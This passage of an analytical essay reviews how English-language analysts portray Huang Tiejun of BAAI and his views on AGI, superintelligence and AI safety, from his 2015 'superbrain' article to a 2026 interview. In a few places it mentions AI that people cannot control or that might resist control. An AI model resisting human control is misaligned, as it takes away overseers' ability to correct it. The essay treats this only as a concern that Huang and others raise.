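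Other people close to Huang do appear by name. The section on expert views cites Zhang Hongjiang on safety spending. It also gives half a slide to Gao Wen, Huang's co-author on the 2021 paper, who had warned in two newspaper articles that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Concordia thought it was important where the articles appeared, because the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department oversee the two newspapers. Gao had briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018.

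The report says little about BAAI itself. Its section on laboratories discusses safety measures that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had recently published details of, but does not mention BAAI. Elsewhere, the report describes visits that Premier Li Qiang and the head of China's economic planning agency made to AI laboratories around the time of the annual legislative session in March 2024. It found only one brief reference to safety in the public material on those visits, on a slide that BAAI had prepared for the premier. This is slight evidence, but it shows BAAI giving safety much less room in front of the premier than it had at the dialogue.

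Huang is absent largely because of how Concordia chose its material. The Spring 2024 report covers events since October 2023, so his June 2023 talk fell outside its period. For its review of 2024, published in early 2025, Concordia AI looked for expert opinion in four places: major conferences, international dialogues, state media and the publications of one government think tank. For conferences, it counted safety sessions at three events that central government ministries support. These did not include BAAI's conference, where Huang is most likely to speak. The review's section on experts cites Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Tsinghua professor Sun Maosong.

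Concordia's review does mention the conference hosted by Huang's institute, BAAI, under company governance, because the heads of four start-ups discussed safety there in June 2024. Concordia quoted these guests, one of whom compared AGI to nuclear bombs for its potential to cause human extinction.

The latest edition in the series is from July 2026. Nothing in the earlier documents suggests that Concordia doubted Huang's concern or thought it unimportant. Its staff knew his work well from the 2021 paper, and they left out what fell outside the questions each report was meant to answer.

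### BAAI and China's safety institute

In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members, including BAAI and Peking University, the two institutions where Huang works. But the people who presented it in Paris, Xue Lan, Yao and Fu Ying, were all from Tsinghua.

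The fullest account of its origins is Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They describe a loose network that represents China abroad and has, as far as they could tell, no staff, budget or testing programme of its own. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. They note that BAAI already ran some safety tests on AI models, and that several Chinese speakers on a panel at its June 2024 conference welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. They treat the panel as the first sign that China might set one up.

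Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped to build the association, Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, but do not name Huang. This choice suits their purpose of explaining who pushed for the association and how. It is unknown whether Huang did any of this work out of public view. Singer and colleagues also note that the United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, and that this could make contact with the association's members harder.

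Karson Elmgren, one of the study's three authors, gave Huang a section of his own in the Logogram essay the following year. Both decisions were probably right, since the study, which left Huang out, was about political influence and the essay was about ideas.

### Why other experts are cited more

Prizes explain the newspaper coverage fairly well. Three of the four scientists the *Financial Times* named had won the Turing Award, and a general reader may well have heard of Hinton. The fourth, Stuart Russell, had convened the dialogues with Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Organisers tend to put their conveners forward. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement of the 2023 Oxford meeting by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes all four conveners. Even Concordia AI named only Bengio when it described the Beijing dialogue to an international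 audience at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But prizes do not explain why specialists cite Xue, Fu, Zeng and Gao, none of whom has a Turing Award.

Being easy to reach in English probably helps. Fu announced the new association in an English-language newspaper, Zeng has briefed the United Nations Security Council, and Xue is dean of a master's programme where about 80 per cent of students come from outside China. Huang has mostly spoken and written in Chinese. This would be a bigger obstacle for a reporter on a deadline than for Concordia, whose staff read Chinese and cited articles Gao published in party newspapers.

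Links to government matter more to policy researchers, who want to know whose advice might reach the leadership. Fu was a vice minister, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Huang also has government ties, through his seat on a national advisory committee, but nothing in these sources compares to Gao's briefing for Xi.

Blunt statements are also quoted more widely. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A journalist can use that as it stands, whereas Huang's point that the discussion could not be closed is more thoughtful but makes a poor headline. Bluntness can't be the whole explanation either, because Wasil and Durgin quoted a sentence from the 2021 paper that is as stark as Yao's, and they didn't name Huang.

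A simpler reason may be that BAAI already had someone to speak for it. Zhang Hongjiang had run the software company Kingsoft and is a foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering. Within about two weeks of the Beijing dialogue, he spoke about AI risk at two public events, one of them a forum where Chinese officials meet foreign business leaders. Concordia called his remarks probably his strongest yet on the subject and listed them under "Expert views on AI Risks". An analyst who wanted to cite one person from BAAI that spring could quote a recent statement from Zhang that included a percentage, while Huang had only signed the Beijing statement.

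## Huang's talks, essays and interviews as analysts describe them

Huang has said far more about advanced AI in his own talks and articles than in the joint statements he signed. English-language writers who draw on the talks and articles describe him in two quite different ways: as a scientist who has thought about the dangers for years but never fully worked out his ideas, and as someone who wants machines more intelligent than people and believes he knows how to build them.

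### The "superbrain" article of 2015

In 2015 Huang published an article on whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. Logogram has the fullest English account of it. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one. He thought engineers could approximate the brain physically or simulate it, and because technology was improving exponentially, he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He argued that machines had better components than the brain and growing stores of data to learn from, and that they could run indefinitely, work together in any number and improve themselves repeatedly.

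The 2021 paper treats self-improvement as a danger, but in 2015 Huang counted it among the machine's strengths. He hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity could escape its physical limits by merging into an "even more magnificent" stage of evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He closed with his own Classical Chinese version of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there to do.

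Elmgren cites the article as the start of Huang's "long history of thinking about advanced AI and related safety issues". The article shows more thinking about advanced AI than about safety. In Elmgren's summary, Huang concedes that things could turn out badly but does not describe how. He took superhuman machines seriously very early, and the article shows that he mostly looked forward to them.

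### The forecasts for 2025 and 2045

Elmgren finds that Huang has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045. In 2015 he expected it to run on analogue hardware. In 2024 he said that in 20 years AIs would perceive the world as people do and be able to do anything people can, orders of magnitude faster. He then asked "还要我们干什么?", which Elmgren translates as "what will be left for us to do?" The Chinese could also have the bleaker meaning "what would anyone still need us for?"

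Huang may have borrowed the 2045 date from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who chose it in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Chinese writers on AI were discussing Kurzweil's forecast in 2015. If Huang did borrow the date, readers can learn little about his reasoning from his keeping to it.

The two dates are compatible, since Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them and expected such machines to arrive about 20 years later. Elmgren leaves readers to decide whether the 2025 prediction came true. Experts disagreed that year. In January, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected statements from leading Chinese scientists, several of whom denied that bigger language models alone would ever reach general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence,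 compared China's progress with such models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

Huang himself thought the question was largely settled a year later. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, a 2026 translation of his interview with the Chinese outlet *The Intellectual*, quotes him as saying that AGI has "already been realized to a certain extent". By his own standards, his timing was about right but he had the route wrong, because the systems that convinced him were trained to predict the next word or symbol, not built by copying a brain.

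This makes his 2045 date harder to interpret. In the interview he distinguishes between general ability and self-awareness. He thinks a system that can do a wide variety of tasks already exists, but that a self-aware one does not yet, or at least that this is an open question. The machine he described in 2024 would do everything people can do, and much faster, which is far beyond what he thinks exists today. One analyst could accurately report that Huang expects AGI around 2045, and another that he thinks it is already here, if neither explained what he meant by the term.

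### Fast and slow dangers

After the 2021 paper, Huang spoke about risk more often and more directly. He said AI is frightening because "it learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people. By 2023 he was pointing out that AI was already superhuman in some narrow ways, with sensors more precise than human sense organs and large language models that had more general knowledge than any one person. He now saw reasons to worry in much the same facts that he had given in 2015 as reasons to expect a superbrain.

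According to Logogram, Huang also distinguishes dangers that arrive suddenly and alarm everyone at once, as the first atomic bomb did, from those that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of poor-quality text from language models in the second group.

Elmgren passes over this distinction quickly, though it is one of Huang's more useful ideas. It helps explain why people might respond too late to a harm that never produces a single shocking event. Huang's main worry is that people could lose control of AI, but Elmgren does not report whether he has in mind one sudden failure or a gradual handover of decisions that people eventually cannot take back. A government would prepare differently for each.

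### The pause letter and the spear

Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, and in mid-2025 he told an interviewer that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had still not come out. Elmgren calls this implausible. OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, which began the shift to models that reason at length before answering. There were also many signs that the company had held back the name "GPT-5" because it feared a modest improvement would disappoint people.

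The dates also count against Huang's remark. A six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of its announcement. Still, Huang was giving the letter credit two years after signing it, which suggests that he didn't regret signing and hadn't thought of it as an empty gesture.

In the same interview, he rejected the idea of slowing AI down. Asked whether advancing capabilities and safety were contradictory aims, he answered that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because they worry it is too sharp. Elmgren notes that the Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield". It comes from an old fable about a merchant who boasted that his spear could pierce anything and his shield could stop anything, but had no answer when someone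 asked what would happen if he used the spear on the shield. Huang faces much the same question because he wants both capabilities and safety to keep improving.

Elmgren calls this position "def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, the view that the best response to dangerous technology is to develop protective technology faster. He finds it hard to reconcile with the letter, writing that a six-month pause may not blunt the spear but "is certainly a break in the sharpening".

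The two are fairly easy to combine as policies. If the danger comes from defences lagging behind capabilities, a pause gives the defences time to catch up. The letter's signatories asked developers to spend the six months working out shared safety protocols, so the letter was partly a proposal to build defences. Someone could also reasonably have wanted a short pause in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 appeared, and preferred other measures by 2025.

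The principles conflict. If it is always wrong to hold back a capability because it might be dangerous, it was also wrong in 2023. Elmgren found no indication that Huang had changed his mind about the letter, and Huang does not seem to have explained when a pause would be justified.

The image of the spear and the shield also suits some dangers better than others. It fits an attack by a person, such as a criminal who uses AI to break into computers. It fits less well when the danger is a machine that people cannot control, which Huang has also warned about, because no person is directing the attack. The best protection then would be to understand and constrain the machine itself, which could well mean developing it more slowly.

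### BAAI's safety research

Huang has said that people should put as much into dealing with the risks as into their enthusiasm for development, although he doubted this was realistic. Elmgren's most serious criticism is that BAAI, Huang's institute, shows no sign of such a balance in how it uses its resources. Elmgren does not count the institute among the major producers of research on AI safety and security. He contrasts Huang with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who also calls for more safety work and supports one of the largest and best groups doing it in China.

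Elmgren gives no figures for BAAI's papers, staff or spending. The institute's work on its ethics principles, the safety forums at its conferences and IDAIS-Beijing mostly consisted of writing principles and bringing people together. Only the safety tests it has run on AI models come close to research, so Elmgren seems right that BAAI isn't a major producer of it. His remark about resources goes a little too far, because conferences and testing also take money and staff.

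It is also unclear how much of this Huang is responsible for today. He stepped down as director in early 2024, and it is not public how much the chairman decides about BAAI's research. The 2021 paper criticized how few people in China worked on AGI safety in the institute's early years.

But Huang's own account of BAAI strengthens the criticism. He says the institute exists to do what universities can't and companies won't. In the 2026 interview he adds that it has fairly stable funding and teams, while companies avoid spending heavily on unproven approaches. Companies often have little commercial reason to fund safety research, so BAAI was already well suited to doing it.

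Zhou has the larger research programme in this comparison, but there is some doubt about its results. Elmgren examined SafeWork-R1, a model from Zhou's laboratory that Zhou presents as safe by design, and could not see that its training differed fundamentally from the standard methods.

### Elmgren's verdict

Logogram suggests that Huang's worries have had so little effect on his work because he expects so much good from AGI. He has also described AGI's "core mission" as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. It would help people deal with climate change and overcome the limits of their bodies, and it would spread into space while humans watched over the earth. Elmgren jokes that "perhaps his p(utopia) is just higher than his p(doom)" (p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI will end in catastrophe). This explanation fits the 2015 article well, since someone with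 such hopes for AGI can take the dangers seriously and still want to go ahead.

Overall, Elmgren finds Huang, Zhou and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Bo broadly reasonable, because they recognise real dangers and ask for work on them. But he thinks their ideas have not faced the kind of hard argument found on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the English-language debate about AI risk takes place. He offers this judgement as a *zhengyou* (诤友), a friend who criticises frankly.

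The criticism is fair where Huang appears to contradict himself within one interview, but less fair as a general test of his thinking. Much of Elmgren's evidence comes from talks and interviews, where few people define their terms carefully. LessWrong contributors might also seem muddled if judged by ten years of their offhand remarks. Huang's written work would be the fairest basis for the charge, but he wrote the longest piece Elmgren examines, the 2021 paper, with six co-authors.

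### Huang as an advocate of superintelligence

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and Huey-Meei Chang study Chinese technology at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their 2021 article for a US National Defense University journal, *China's “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, uses a talk that Elmgren leaves out. Huang gave it in January 2019 at a conference on beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico, in a session on whether people should build superintelligence.

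In the analysts' account, Huang says "absolutely we should" build superintelligence. He argues that humanity is only one stage, that people evolve too slowly to compete with machines, and that superintelligence will arrive sooner or later, "so why wait?" He adds that even if people care only about human interests, they need it to solve problems too big for them to work out alone.

Hannas and Chang print this as a continuous first-person quotation, but they explain in an endnote that they "synthesized" it from his address. A reader who skips the note will take it for his exact words. They use it to support the claim that brain-inspired research leads towards AGI, but the quotation doesn't mention the brain. The link appears only in the endnote, where they report that BAAI's research plan for 2020 aimed partly at a system that works like a brain and outperforms one.

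The talk is still important evidence. The Future of Life Institute organised the conference and, four years later, published the pause letter that Huang signed. He also began by saying that he disagreed with his colleagues, apparently meaning the other speakers, so in 2019, at least, he wasn't telling foreign safety researchers what they wanted to hear.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, go further and call Huang "an outspoken advocate of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). They cite a China Computer Federation web page from October 2019 that summarizes his remarks. In the summary, he describes superintelligence as an "evolutionary trend" and argues that human limitations should not restrict technology. The description is reasonable for 2019. But the report came out in July 2022, a year after the paper on AGI risk that lists Huang as an author, and its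 entry on him does not mention that paper or any concern about safety.

In their 2025 study, the Georgetown researchers describe Huang as doubting that language models alone will lead to general AI. He named three routes to it, which were models trained on huge amounts of data, models that learn by acting in an environment, and brain emulation. He thought language models would keep improving with scale but would need to be combined with the other approaches. By 2026 he favoured next-token prediction much more strongly, calling it the only method that works for every kind of data. He still thought that text was not enough and that models should also learn from scientific measurements of the physical world.

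### The 2026 interview

*The Intellectual* interviewed Huang after *Nature* published BAAI's paper on Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video by next-token prediction. Geopolitechs took the headline of its translation, "The Path to AGI Has Been Found", from the interview. Neither Huang nor the interviewer mentions danger or safety in the translation.

Huang's view on whether researchers must understand AI before building it still bears on safety. When the interviewer asks whether a model can count as generally intelligent if researchers cannot explain how it works, Huang calls that way of thinking "bookish". He says the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics, and that people who insist on a complete theory first might not build AI in 300 years. "Understanding the principles is not necessary," he says, meaning that it should not be a precondition.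 He admits that he used to think differently. He now thinks the priority is "engineering and scaling", and that later researchers can discover the principles.

The 2021 paper, by contrast, listed unexplainable models as the first risk. Huang could reply that he was defending BAAI's work against scientific purists and that a model can be intelligent whether or not it is safe, which would be a fair answer to the interviewer's question. But he also says that innovation should not stop for lack of an explanation, and his comparison with aircraft works badly for machines that might resist control. An early aeroplane that nobody fully understood could kill its pilot and a few bystanders, whereas Huang has warned that AI could do much greater harm.

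### Different statements or different readers

The two portraits differ partly because Huang said different things on different occasions. The Georgetown researchers base their case that he champions superintelligence on remarks from 2019, before ChatGPT. Most of the warnings that Elmgren quotes came later, when many other scientists had also become more worried. But Huang was as confident about building AGI in his 2026 interview as he had been in 2019, so he didn't simply turn from enthusiast to worrier.

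The writers' interests also affected which material they used. Elmgren chose three scientists who were among the most vocal on safety, so he began with Huang's warnings, though he included the hopeful passages too. The Georgetown researchers wanted to show that China's scientific establishment welcomes general AI, to support their case that the United States should monitor Chinese research. In the 2022 report, they list "AI safety research (or announcements)" among possible signs of progress towards advanced AI. They add in a note that China joins safety projects to win trust and discourage scrutiny. On that reading, Huang's signature on a safety statement would give them no reason to revise their view of him, and might even confirm it.

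Geopolitechs had another purpose. Its *What is AGI*, an introduction to Zhu Songchun's views, explains that Chinese officials say little in public about AGI, and that some foreigners fill the gap by imagining a secret Manhattan Project. A leading Chinese scientist answers that speculation directly when he defines AGI in an interview and explains how he expects to reach it, whether or not he discusses the risks.

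Huang's own laboratory also presents him to English readers as a builder. Peking University hosts a short summary of his May 2025 *Beijing News* interview. The summary is about making BAAI a world-class institute and the "first stop" for AI talent in Beijing, and it does not mention safety.
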